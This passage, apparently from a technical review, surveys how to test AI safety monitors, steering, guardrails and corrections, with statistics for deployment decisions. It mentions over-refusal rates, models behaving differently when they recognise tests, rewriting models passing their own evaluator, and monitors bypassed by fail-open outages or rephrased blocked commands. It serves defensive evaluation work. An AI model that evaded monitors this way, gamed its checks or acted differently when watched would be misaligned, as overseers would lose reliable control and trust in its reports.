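| 3 | 8.3% | 82.6% | 9.1% |
| No limit | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% |

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, so each new draft has a 50% chance of being harmful and the monitor has a 10% chance of missing each harmful draft, whatever happened on earlier attempts. Real drafts for one prompt resemble each other, and a monitor that has missed one harmful draft may well miss the next for the same reason. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to allocate computing power to imperfect checkers, therefore models the correlation between repeated checks.

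The share of harmful drafts also varies by prompt. If 90% of the drafts for a prompt are harmful, blocking releases harm in 9% of requests and unlimited regeneration in 47%. Such prompts also go through the loop most often. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in programming, where unit tests served as the checker. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder ones, wrong code was more likely to pass the tests. When wrong code was penalized, extra attempts soon stopped helping and then made the result worse.

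The numbers change if the second draft is better than the first. Suppose the system tells the model what was wrong, only 5% of second drafts are harmful, and the system blocks if the monitor flags again. Users then receive harmful answers to 5.2% of requests, barely more than if the system blocked at the first flag, and acceptable answers to about 93%. Whether regeneration is worthwhile depends on the quality of the second draft, which no benchmark of monitors measures.

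### Training, steering and monitoring on the same models

Researchers usually test steering against other steering methods and monitors against other monitors. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares both with what a developer would otherwise use, then connects a monitor to several corrections and measures the resulting outputs.

For control, the main alternative was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the better one. DPO changes the weights, so it isn't an inference-time intervention. The three steering methods were contrastive activation addition, steering along a direction learned by a probe, and flow-based steering, which moves activations along a learned path instead of adding one fixed vector. All of them used the same number of examples from the same dataset.

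The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary, harmless instructions, as a company might do to adapt a model to its own work. They did not repeat the safety training or rebuild the steering vectors. The table gives averages over three open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The harmful-compliance rates are also averaged over two kinds of jailbreak.

| Method | Harmful compliance, before | Harmful compliance, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
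|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 56% | 21% | 17% |
| DPO | 2% | 29% | 28% | 18% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 35% | 57% | 22% | 16% |
| Probe-based steering | 35% | 56% | 20% | 16% |
| Flow-based steering | 25% | 48% | 28% | 31% |

DPO gave the strongest protection both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmless data removed much of it. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful compliance under DPO rose from about 6% to 50%. The 50% is an average of two kinds of jailbreak, one at 87% and the other at 13%. The untreated model also became much less safe, so the fine-tuning weakened its original refusal training as well.

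Two of the three steering methods did almost nothing at the strengths tested. The third, flow-based steering, was useful mainly when good data was scarce. On the smallest model, with 200 carefully filtered pairs, flow-based steering reduced harmful compliance under one jailbreak to 27%, compared with 34% for DPO. With all 5,406 pairs, DPO reduced it to 0.3%, while flow-based steering stayed at 26%.

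### The false block rate a threshold was meant to give

Guan and colleagues also compared four activation probes with two text monitors on responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Both text monitors had slightly higher AUROC (the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful response above a random safe one), at least 0.995 compared with 0.982 for the best probe.

They set each threshold on a calibration sample, aiming for a false block rate of 1% or 5%, and then measured the rate on new responses.

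| Monitor | Caught, 1% target | False blocks, 1% target | Caught, 5% target | False blocks, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging all tokens | 89.6% | 3.9% | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Probe using the worst 16-token stretch | 92.8% | 6.8% | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 92.8% | 0.2% | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 96.8% | 5.6% |

At the 5% target, the averaging probe caught more unsafe responses than Qwen3Guard but wrongly flagged more than three times as many safe ones, so the "caught" column alone is not enough to choose between them. A report should give the false block rate measured on fresh data alongside the target.

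Small calibration samples make this worse. In a separate test, in which the monitors read responses as the model wrote them, the researchers used 28 safe responses to set the thresholds and kept another 172 for testing. Five percent of 28 is between one and two responses, and the resulting false block rates ranged from 1.7% to 16.3%.

Probes remained far cheaper. When the 16-token probe reused the model's own activations, Qwen3Guard needed roughly 760,000 times as much extra computation.

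### Turning flags into safer answers

To test corrections, Guan and colleagues used the 16-token probe to score finished answers from the DPO-trained models. After the harmless fine-tuning, blocking flagged answers cut the 14-billion-parameter model's harmful-compliance rate from 0.500 to 0.042. The rate before fine-tuning, without a monitor, was 0.058, so blocking more than made up for the lost safety training, at least for these two kinds of jailbreak. Over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts rose from 0.108 to 0.124, or four more refusals.

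Regeneration did as well as blocking on this model, also reaching 0.042, and its over-refusal rate of 0.120 differed from blocking's by one prompt in 250. The model made one new attempt rather than redrawing until something passed. It was instructed to act as a safety editor, replace harmful help with a brief refusal and, where useful, a safe alternative, and otherwise keep the useful content. The instruction improved the second draft, as in the favourable version of the example above.

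On the other models, regeneration had more varied results, while blocking consistently reduced harm. Guan and colleagues describe regeneration as effective in their setting, which used larger models. Small models may be worse at following the editor's instruction, which would make regeneration least reliable on the models that most need it. A third correction, generating the answer again with stronger flow-based steering, sometimes increased harmful compliance.

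A higher detection score does not guarantee a safer outcome. On the smallest model's responses, the fine-tuned text monitor had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.968 against 0.962), but blocking with it left harmful compliance at 4.5% and 5.1% on the two jailbreaks, compared with 2.2% and 3.5% for the probe. Both thresholds were meant to flag 5% of safe replies, but the text monitor flagged 2.2% and the probe 5.9%. The probe probably stopped more harm because it flagged more replies overall, both safe and harmful.

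Those extra false flags did not affect legitimate users in this test. Over-refusal on harmless prompts was 40.4% with either monitor and with none. The safe replies that the monitors wrongly flagged were all answers to jailbreak prompts, and replacing those with refusals does little harm. The same 5.9% rate on ordinary traffic would be a serious nuisance to users.

Several conditions limit the result. The jailbreaks did not adapt to the monitor, and some of the models came from a single training run. The system held back each answer until it was complete, so users would have had to wait. The researchers obtained the activations by feeding each answer through the separate 32-billion-parameter model, which removes the probe's compute savings. To get both those savings and the recovered safety, a developer would need a probe inside the deployed model to work as well, which this experiment did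 not test.

### When a correct flag comes too late

Blocking a finished answer works because nobody has read it yet. But an agent affects the world as it works, and harm can become unavoidable while each step still looks acceptable. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a method from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft within safe limits.

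Their guardrail, ReGuard, starts from a margin ℓ that measures the distance to failure. For a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the cost of the cart. The value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ ]

Each possible route has a smallest margin, and V is the largest of these. Suppose turning left now leads to margins of 3, 2 and 1, while turning right leads to 3, 2 and −1 whatever the driver does afterwards. The smallest margin is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so V is 1, and the car achieves it by turning left. A guard that checks only the next step would allow the right turn, because the next margin is 3 in both directions.

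ReGuard learns to estimate this number for each proposed action. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate. Training the monitor and the recovery policy together makes the monitor flag actions early enough for the recovery to work.

Pandya and colleagues tested a guardrail whose monitor and recovery policy were trained separately. In a simulated driving task, the recovery policy reached the goal safely 81.9% of the time when it drove throughout. They then used it as the fallback for a monitor that had learned to predict whether the *next* action would cause a failure, and the combination hardly improved on having no guardrail. The monitor often flagged the danger only when the car could no longer avoid the obstacle.

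When the same monitor simply stopped the car, it had the lowest failure rate of any guardrail in the test, but its success rate was no higher than with no guardrail. It prevented crashes by ending the simulation before they happened, whereas a real car at speed can't stop instantly.

When ReGuard drove throughout, it reached the goal 77.3% of the time and failed 18.8% of the time. An ideal version with full knowledge of the simulation reached the goal 85.2% of the time. As a shield for three other models, ReGuard gave the highest success rate each time. Its weakness was that it overestimated its ability to recover, and it classified only 56% of the actions that led to failure as unsafe.

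A correction is weaker still when it depends on a person acting on it. In another experiment, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver. The researchers supplied the right manoeuvre, so ReGuard only had to put it into words. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with a driver who was open to advice, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with one who listened only when the advice sounded urgent.

This evidence comes from small simulated worlds. The shopping test had eight starting carts, and GPT-4o without special training tied with ReGuard at seven out of eight. Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably detects when harm has occurred, which few office or software tasks have. But the finding about late flags doesn't depend on the method and applies to any agent whose actions are hard to undo.

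### Repairs that satisfy the evaluator

Commercial systems increasingly try to fix an answer instead of discarding it. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. The researchers work for Responsible AI Labs, which sells such a system.

RAIL Guard scores each answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy, fairness and transparency. Of 4,276 answers from four commercial models, 426 fell below the overall threshold of 7. The researchers tested three ways of repairing these, with up to three attempts per answer. Block-and-retry asked for a new answer without saying what was wrong. In the server rewrite, a separate safety-tuned model edited the answer. In self-repair, the original model received the detailed scores and tried again. An answer "converged" if it ended above the threshold. Another model rated usefulness from 1 to 5, on which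 the failing answers had started at 4.70.

| Repair | Converged, all eight qualities | Converged, five fixable qualities | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-and-retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Server rewrite | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| Self-repair | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |

The server rewrite brought nearly all answers above the threshold by RAIL Guard's own measure, but made them 22% less useful. Self-repair preserved usefulness but left many more answers below the threshold. Verma and colleagues explain part of that gap by setting aside transparency, accountability and inclusivity. Between 82% and 93% of all answers failed on these three criteria, and rewriting rarely improved them. Of the 169 answers that self-repair failed to bring above the threshold, 21 ended up worse than they began.

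These figures are little evidence about harm, because only 0.9% of the answers failed on safety itself. A low score more often reflected a problem such as missing sources. The trade-off between repair and usefulness may well hold for harmful answers too, but someone would have to test it on them.

The evaluator that guided the repairs also decided whether they had worked, so a rewriting model could learn to pass its checks without improving the answer. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. In that study, a model rewrote 1,712 answers containing bad advice for use as training data. Under a strict standard, the judge that had checked the rewrites still failed 0.47% of them, while a newer model applying the same standard failed 7.9%. Neither figure comes from live traffic, but the 17-fold difference is a strong reason to have a model or person with no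 role in the repair judge the final answers.

### Giving an agent feedback instead of a refusal

Corrective feedback looks more promising for agents, because their errors are often specific enough to name. In *Guardian Agent Bench* (2026), Naik, Xu and colleagues, most of whom work for the agent company Vectara, built a benchmark of 580 tasks, such as managing a calendar or answering a customer. Their guardrail intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or explains what is wrong, for example that a user ID is missing. The agent can revise its plan twice. If the problem remains, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person, attaching the full history.

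With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, adding the guardrail fixed 30 of the 151 tasks that had failed without it and caused failures in 2 of the 429 that had succeeded. Reporting the two counts separately is good practice because a single score would have shown only the net gain of 28 tasks, or about 5 percentage points.

The guardrail also beat a plain safety instruction in the system prompt on all six models tested, though for DeepSeek-V3.2 the instruction alone provided 5.5 of a possible 7.7 points. Most failures were ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out a necessary tool call, so the 20% recovery rate doesn't measure how often the guardrail prevented harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the guardrail and the judge of the results. The agent's behaviour varies between runs, so some of the 30 recovered tasks might have succeeded on a second try without the guardrail.

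Verma and colleagues ran a closer test of unsafe actions, with 400 scenarios on each of four models. Without a guardrail, 10.6% of runs included an unsafe tool call. Checking each call before it ran reduced this to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise a blocked plan reduced it to 7.1%. That further drop is about 10 runs in 1,600 and could easily be chance. Most of the overall 33% reduction came from checking and blocking. Agents completed as many tasks as before. None of the 31 revisions switched to a different unsafe call, but with so few revisions, the true rate could still be several per cent.

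### Testing the whole loop

Correction success is the share of correctly flagged cases that end in a harmless and useful result. The tester collects harmful drafts or actions that the monitor caught, runs the correction, and has an independent judge grade the results. The natural baseline is to block the same flagged cases outright. If rewriting lets through more harm than blocking would, the operator can compare that extra harm with the number of useful answers gained.

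Damage to good outputs needs a separate test, because false flags are too rare to wait for. A quicker method is to send a few hundred acceptable drafts straight into the correction step, as if the monitor had flagged them, and count how many lose content, change meaning or turn into refusals. If the step ruins 30% of them and the monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable drafts in use, the step will ruin about 0.12% of all acceptable drafts. The sample should lean towards acceptable drafts that look dangerous, because monitors tend to flag those most often.

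Timing matters most for agents. For each harmful run in the test set, reviewers mark the last step at which someone could still have prevented or undone the damage, and a flag after that step counts as a miss. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared monitors on 72 recorded agent runs. One that looked for dangerous commands caught 44.7% of violations, often too late to help because it could react only when the dangerous command appeared. The paper's own monitor, which tracks how risk builds up over a session, caught 94.7% and gave 3.7 steps of warning, but it also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs.

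More accurate monitors are sometimes slower to react. In tests on maths solutions, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that the monitors that caught the most errors caught them much later than the others did. For text that streams to a user, the tester has to record whether the flag came before the first harmful sentence, because a flag a third of the way through an answer could be early or late depending on where the harm is.

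A team choosing a retry limit should test each candidate limit and count harmful, acceptable, blocked and handed-over requests separately, as in the table for the hypothetical prompt. Grouping prompts by how often their first draft is harmful will show whether retries let more harmful outputs past the monitor on the prompts that most often produce them. The limit should apply to all attempts in a session, because otherwise an agent that rephrases a blocked command may get a fresh set of tries.

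Both the check and the correction add delay. In the *SafetyDrift* tests, a language model that judged every step took 588 milliseconds per step, or about half a minute over a 50-step session. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that judging every step with a second model also costs more than running the agent. Regeneration delays some requests more than others. With no retry limit, the hypothetical prompt needs 1.8 drafts on average, but 9% of requests need more than three. An average response time would not show these longer delays, so the report should also give the delay for the slowest 5% or 1% of requests.

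The last test is to make the monitor fail on purpose. It can time out, crash or, as some reasoning models do, return no verdict. The software around it then either lets everything through ("fails open") or stops everything ("fails closed"). Suppose the monitor in the hypothetical example blocks flagged drafts but is down for 1% of requests. Failing open raises the harmful share from 5% to about 5.5%, while failing closed keeps it just under 5% but turns away that 1% of requests. These figures apply if outages are random. If long or adversarial inputs make the monitor fail, an attacker can use them to bypass a monitor that fails open.

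Failing closed, which means stopping the agent when a safety component fails, can itself cause harm. An agent that stops after deleting an old database but before restoring the new copy causes the damage the monitor was meant to prevent. The operator therefore has to choose a response for each kind of action. For example, while the monitor is down, the system could refuse to start anything irreversible but let the agent finish or undo a step already under way. The tester then makes the monitor, the rewriting model and the human reviewer unavailable one at a time during real tasks, and checks that the system responds as the operator chose.

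## How much evidence is enough to deploy, and when does it expire?

All the tests described so far produce estimates, and a test can look reassuring just because it was too small to detect a problem. Before deploying, an operator needs to know how large a loss the results can't rule out.

### Why "no significant loss" proves little

A loss is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Small tests seldom find significant losses, even when the intervention does damage. In the over-refusal experiment described earlier, a steering vector lowered Llama 8B's safety score on familiar harmful prompts by 4 points. The loss was not significant, but 4 points was still the best estimate, and the true loss could have been larger.

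A confidence interval shows how much larger the true loss could plausibly be than the measured loss. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. Suppose the interval for a loss runs from −1 to 9 points. It includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of 9 points.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) distinguishes "no difference detected" from non-inferiority, which is usually what an operator needs to establish. An intervention is non-inferior on some property if any loss it causes is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The operator declares the acceptance margin ε, measures the loss and accepts the result only if

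estimated loss + 1.96 × standard error < ε

The left side is the upper end of the 95% interval, and the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from test to test. Under this rule, a test that is too small tends to fail instead of passing by default. The Llama 8B result would have failed any margin of 4 points or less, because the upper end of an interval can't be below the estimate.

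The operator should set the margin according to how much harm it would permit. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 200 additional harmful answers a month. The operator has to decide whether that is tolerable before seeing the results, since almost any result would pass with a margin chosen afterwards. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call tools, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the researchers had seen their main results. All five comparisons fell within that margin, but the researchers rightly call the finding exploratory.

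Declared margins seem to be rare. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one shrunk to run on fewer computing resources) performs as well as the original, and found that none had a numerical margin declared in advance.

### A worked example with paired prompts

In a hypothetical test, an operator sets a margin of 2 points and runs 1,000 harmful prompts twice, with steering off and with steering on. For 950 prompts, steering makes no difference to whether the answer is harmful. Another 30 change from safe to harmful, and 20 change from harmful to safe. With b for the first kind of change, c for the second and n for the number of prompts,

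loss = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The loss is 1 point and the standard error is about 0.7 points. The table shows what happens if the same proportions appear in a smaller or larger test.

| Prompts | Safe to harmful | Harmful to safe | Loss | 95% interval for the loss | Significant loss? | Within the 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 point | −3.4 to 5.4 | No | Not shown |
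| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 1 point | −0.4 to 2.4 | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 60 | 40 | 1 point | 0.02 to 1.98 | Yes | Yes |

Only the largest test shows a statistically significant loss, and it is also the only one that passes. An operator who looked for "no significant loss" would have rejected it, even though it is the only test that rules out larger losses, and accepted the other two.

Using the same prompts in both conditions saves a lot of testing. If about 8% of answers are harmful in each condition, separate sets of prompts would have to be about three times as large to give the same precision. Singh found that pairing reduced the required number of test items by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark.

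For an 80% chance of passing, the operator needs roughly

n = 7.85 d / (ε − δ)²

where d is the share of prompts whose outcome changes and δ is the true loss, both written as fractions. With d = 0.05 and a margin of 0.02, an intervention that causes no loss needs about 980 prompts. One that causes a true loss of 1 point needs about 3,900. Halving the margin multiplies the requirement for a harmless intervention by four.

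The number of changed outcomes matters more than the net loss suggests. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths questions, and their scores differed by only 0.58 points. Underneath, 9.1% of answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the reverse. Singh calculates that showing a difference of less than 2 points in either direction would take 2,730 questions. (The formula behind that figure gives the intended 80% chance of success for a test in one direction. For a test in both directions, the chance is about 60%, and 80% would take about 3,800 questions.)

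In a safety test, someone should read the prompts whose responses changed from safe to harmful. Thirty new failures spread across many subjects are less worrying than 30 about one weapon. Some of the changes will come from random variation in the model's outputs, and running the test twice with the intervention off shows roughly how many.

An operator who tests several properties should also allow for tests that fail by chance. If an intervention damages none of five properties and each test has an independent 80% chance of passing, all five pass only 33% of the time. Larger tests are a better way to reduce these failures than wider margins.

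### What small samples can rule out

Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from nine misses among the 52 real overreaching actions described earlier. The 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful actions in a million, the classifier might therefore miss about 90 to 300.

That interval uses Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The standard textbook formula gives about 7% to 28%. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred test items. When a test finds no failures, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 0%.

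A better bound for zero failures follows from asking how high the true rate could be without making the result surprising. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and with 3,000 trials it is about 0.1%. None of the 720 prompt-injection attempts against auto mode succeeded, which puts the upper bound on their success rate at about 0.4%. But attacks on the latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks bypassed. Showing that the rate is lower with auto mode would take more than 3,300 independent attempts without a success.

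### Repeats are not independent trials

The 3/n rule requires independent trials. If the 720 attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, they included only 72 different attacks. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so the repeats add little information about how it would handle a new attack. Counting each scenario once raises the upper bound to about 4%.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and gives the example of a network simulation that tracks a million data packets. If all the packets come from one run, the researcher has a million measurements of that one run.

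The right bound for auto mode probably lies somewhere between 0.4% and 4%. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.3%. But nobody can estimate ρ from a test in which every attempt failed, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios.

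When some attempts succeed, the simplest method is to calculate an average for each scenario and then an interval across those averages. The same applies to non-inferiority tests. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes one for clustered data that uses the margin as before but adjusts the confidence bound for the clusters. For the experiment that combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, this means checking how much the loss varies among the 25 jailbreaks instead of treating all 2,500 combinations as independent.

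With a fixed testing budget, testing new scenarios is usually more useful than repeating old ones many times. A few repeats still help, because they show whether an attack that fails once sometimes succeeds on another try.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer can use labelled data to find a threshold that keeps a monitor's misses below a target, rather than choosing a threshold first and then measuring how often the monitor misses. Conformal calibration methods do this with a mathematical guarantee. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal calibration to medical summaries written by language models. It flags summary sentences that the source doesn't support, and source sentences that the summary should have covered but didn't.

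For unsupported sentences, a document counts as a failure if CARE leaves at least one of them unflagged. CARE tries different thresholds on n labelled documents and chooses the one with the fewest flags that satisfies

(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target, 15% in the main experiments. With 350 documents, CARE can accept up to 51 failures, because 52/351 is 14.8% and 53/351 is 15.1%. Adding 1 to the failures allows for the possibility that the next document will also fail. The guarantee is that the chance of failure on a new document is at most 15%, averaged over the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn.

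For missing content, CARE uses a different method, which gives 95% confidence that it fails to flag at most 15% of omissions on average. The method needs at least 19 labelled documents, for the same reason as the 3/n rule. At a true failure rate of 15%, 18 documents would all pass by chance 5.4% of the time, and 19 would all pass 4.6% of the time.

Both guarantees assume that new documents come from the same population as the calibration documents. They also cover only averages, so one group of patients could have a much higher failure rate without breaking either guarantee.

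When Bedi and colleagues split each of five datasets at random, so that the assumption held, average failure rates were below the 15% target, at 5.7% to 12.8% for unsupported sentences and 2.0% to 10.4% for omissions. Calibration was worthwhile because detectors at their default threshold of 0.5 exceeded the target in five of seven settings. But CARE was still inefficient on the three datasets with the longest documents, where it had to flag 62% to 72% of the source sentences for review.

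The researchers then deliberately violated the assumption. When they applied omission thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another, 19 of the 20 transfers still met the target, and the other reached 15.5%. When they calibrated on short documents and tested on long ones, the failure rate for unsupported sentences in hospital discharge summaries was 17.5%, compared with 12.7% when they mixed the lengths.

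Those overshoots are small, but a conformal guarantee no longer limits how large the error can be once the traffic changes. The omission thresholds had started well below 15%, which left room for the error to grow. In the earlier tests on Swahili, a monitor meant to flag 1% of safe conversations flagged 98.4%.

The guarantee also depends on the labels, which GPT-5 supplied. To test this dependence, Bedi and colleagues removed some of the hallucination labels, concentrating on sentences that CARE's scoring model wrongly considered supported. The failure rate on discharge summaries rose to 27.1%. The test was deliberately pessimistic, but a labelling model and a monitor from the same developer could plausibly miss the same errors.

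An operator could calibrate a guard's miss rate on harmful requests in the same way. The guarantee would be reasonable for misuse that resembles past traffic, but it would not cover attackers who study the guard and adapt their requests to it, because those requests would no longer come from the same population as the calibration data.

### Why a fixed test set wears out

A developer who keeps revising an intervention until it passes a test will eventually pass by luck. An intervention whose true loss equals the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing the non-inferiority test. If a developer tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Results from versions tested on the same prompts aren't fully independent, but reusing the prompts still makes the final score too optimistic. This is another reason to save held-out prompts for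 the final decision.

The scoring rule also has to stay fixed. In a small test of one model, Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from the same replies, and measured accuracy on maths questions rose from 23% to 57%. A developer who could choose the rule after seeing both scores could report whichever score better supported their case.

A fixed set of prompts also can't show how often people succeed by trying something else after a refusal. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. People who learn from each failure may do better. The tests of Gemini's misuse probes showed that a detector can improve on fixed prompts without greatly reducing the success of attackers who adapt. For determined misuse, the effort needed to get past a safeguard is a more useful measure than the success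 rate per prompt.

### When a prompt looks like a test

Models may also behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, so a test could misrepresent how they treat ordinary users. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models and varied only the framing. The models complied 18.0% of the time with the original wording, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

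The results from Nayan and colleagues suggest that framing can move a safety score in either direction. They are weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that benchmarks overstate safety. The result for graded prompts fits that conclusion, but the result for "real" prompts doesn't, because models were also more careful when told that nobody was testing them. A sentence claiming that a situation is real may itself look like part of a test.

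Calling the situation hypothetical raised one 7-billion-parameter model's compliance by 30 points. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a hypothetical framing cut another model's outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7% but raised its compliance only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so counting refusals alone would have exaggerated the danger.

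Whether these effects were detected depended on the scoring method. Across 140 combinations of model and framing, a language model judge found 21 significant changes, while a search for refusal phrases found one. All the models tested were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in the largest systems.

Nayan and colleagues recommend pairing evaluation-like prompts with deployment-like prompts that ask for the same thing. The operator can run both versions with the intervention on and off. If a guard prevents 10 harmful answers per 100 in the test-like version and 3 per 100 in the ordinary one, the 3 is the better guide to its effect in deployment. The operator can estimate how much of any gap is noise by running identical harmless prompts under different labels. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, this noise averaged 0.14 points.

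### From test results to a deployment decision

Whether a system with a given miss rate is safe enough depends on who would exploit the misses and how much damage they could do. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that explicitly connects the miss rate to that risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant. The paper is a collaboration between the UK's AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

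The case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the assistant, with safeguards, doesn't increase expected harm above a threshold T. The evidence comes from a red team, people hired to get past the safeguards. The developer gives them a set of harmful requests and records how many they get answered as they spend more time. The developer tests other safeguards, such as account bans, separately and adds the delay they cause.

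An "uplift model" then converts delay into risk. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would reach a 5% chance of success after 30 days, and getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days. The novice now reaches 5% after 50 days, and some people will have given up by then. The added risk is

uplift = a · D · ∫ [p_with(t) − p_without(t)] f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from one success, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The two p terms are the chances of success after time t, first with the safeguarded assistant and then with no assistant.

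In a simplified example, ten people a year try to cause harm, and each success causes 100 units of damage. Averaged over the time they are willing to spend, 1% would succeed without the assistant, 5% with an unprotected assistant and 1.5% with a safeguarded one. The unprotected assistant adds 10 × 0.04 × 100 = 40 units of expected damage a year, and the safeguarded one adds 5. If the threshold T for added damage is 8 units a year, the developer can deploy only with the safeguards.

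The developer keeps testing after launch. If the estimated risk is heading towards the threshold T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether that deadline is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T.

This gives the red team's results a clear role in the decision. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the link between safeguard tests and risk estimates as its main contribution. But the risk estimates are weak. Clymer and colleagues call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The number of attempts and the damage from each success come from expert judgement, and the estimated risk is proportional to both. If there are 20 attempts a year in the simplified example instead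 of 10, the safeguarded assistant adds 10 units and exceeds the threshold, even though the safeguards work as well as before.

The model also treats time as the only way the assistant affects risk. Experts can compensate by choosing cautious values throughout, but too much caution would produce false alarms and block safe deployments. The one-month policy suits only slow harms. If someone could cause damage within days of finding a weakness, the developer would respond too late, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

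Another premise is that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment. The example case supports this partly with two claims from May 2025: that models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing, and that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own. A developer would have to establish both again for a current model. The second would be especially hard to establish for an agent with access to important systems.

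Despite these weaknesses, writing out the case shows which assumptions the decision depends on. An operator can vary the most uncertain assumptions and see whether the decision changes. If it does, more red-teaming won't settle whether to deploy, and the operator needs better evidence about the threat or a larger safety margin.

### When earlier results stop applying

Test results describe the system and traffic tested, so a change to either can make them obsolete. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026), part of a framework for assessing AI in criminal justice, tells vendors to return for a full new assessment after a major system change, an extension to new uses or populations, or evidence of unexpected behaviour or systematic errors. Systems that pose a substantial risk also need yearly reassessment.

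For inference-time interventions, the triggers can be more specific.

| Event | Results that need replacing |
|---|---|
| New base model | All results for the complete system, and all results for steering, probes and output guards |
| Fine-tuning | The same results, even if the training data was harmless |
| Changed safety policy | Error rates, because some requests now have a different correct label |
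| Changed threshold | Error rates and the results of corrections |
| New version of a guard or its instructions | Error rates, corrections and any conformal guarantee |
| New tool or input channel | Coverage, and error rates on the new actions or inputs |
| New language or group of users | Error rates and control properties for that traffic |
| Traffic alarm | Error rates and guarantees, until someone has labelled a recent sample |

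The first two rows have the most evidence, from the earlier tests of replaced and fine-tuned models. A new model can also increase the work needed to keep a guarantee. When Bedi and colleagues changed the model that wrote the summaries and recalibrated CARE, failure rates stayed within the target, but the share of summary sentences flagged as possibly unsupported rose from about 14% to between 37% and 62%.

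Some changes don't require repeating every test. An input guard gives the same verdicts whichever model it is used with, so changing the model doesn't affect the guard's error rates on a fixed set of requests. An operator who has stored a guard's scores can calculate error rates for a new threshold without rerunning anything. But if the new threshold flags more answers, the correction step will receive cases that nobody has tested.

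Evidence can also go out of date when the operator changes nothing, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends regularly reassessing safeguards, even those that were strong enough at launch. A sensible expiry date depends on how quickly attackers learn and how quickly a failure could cause harm.

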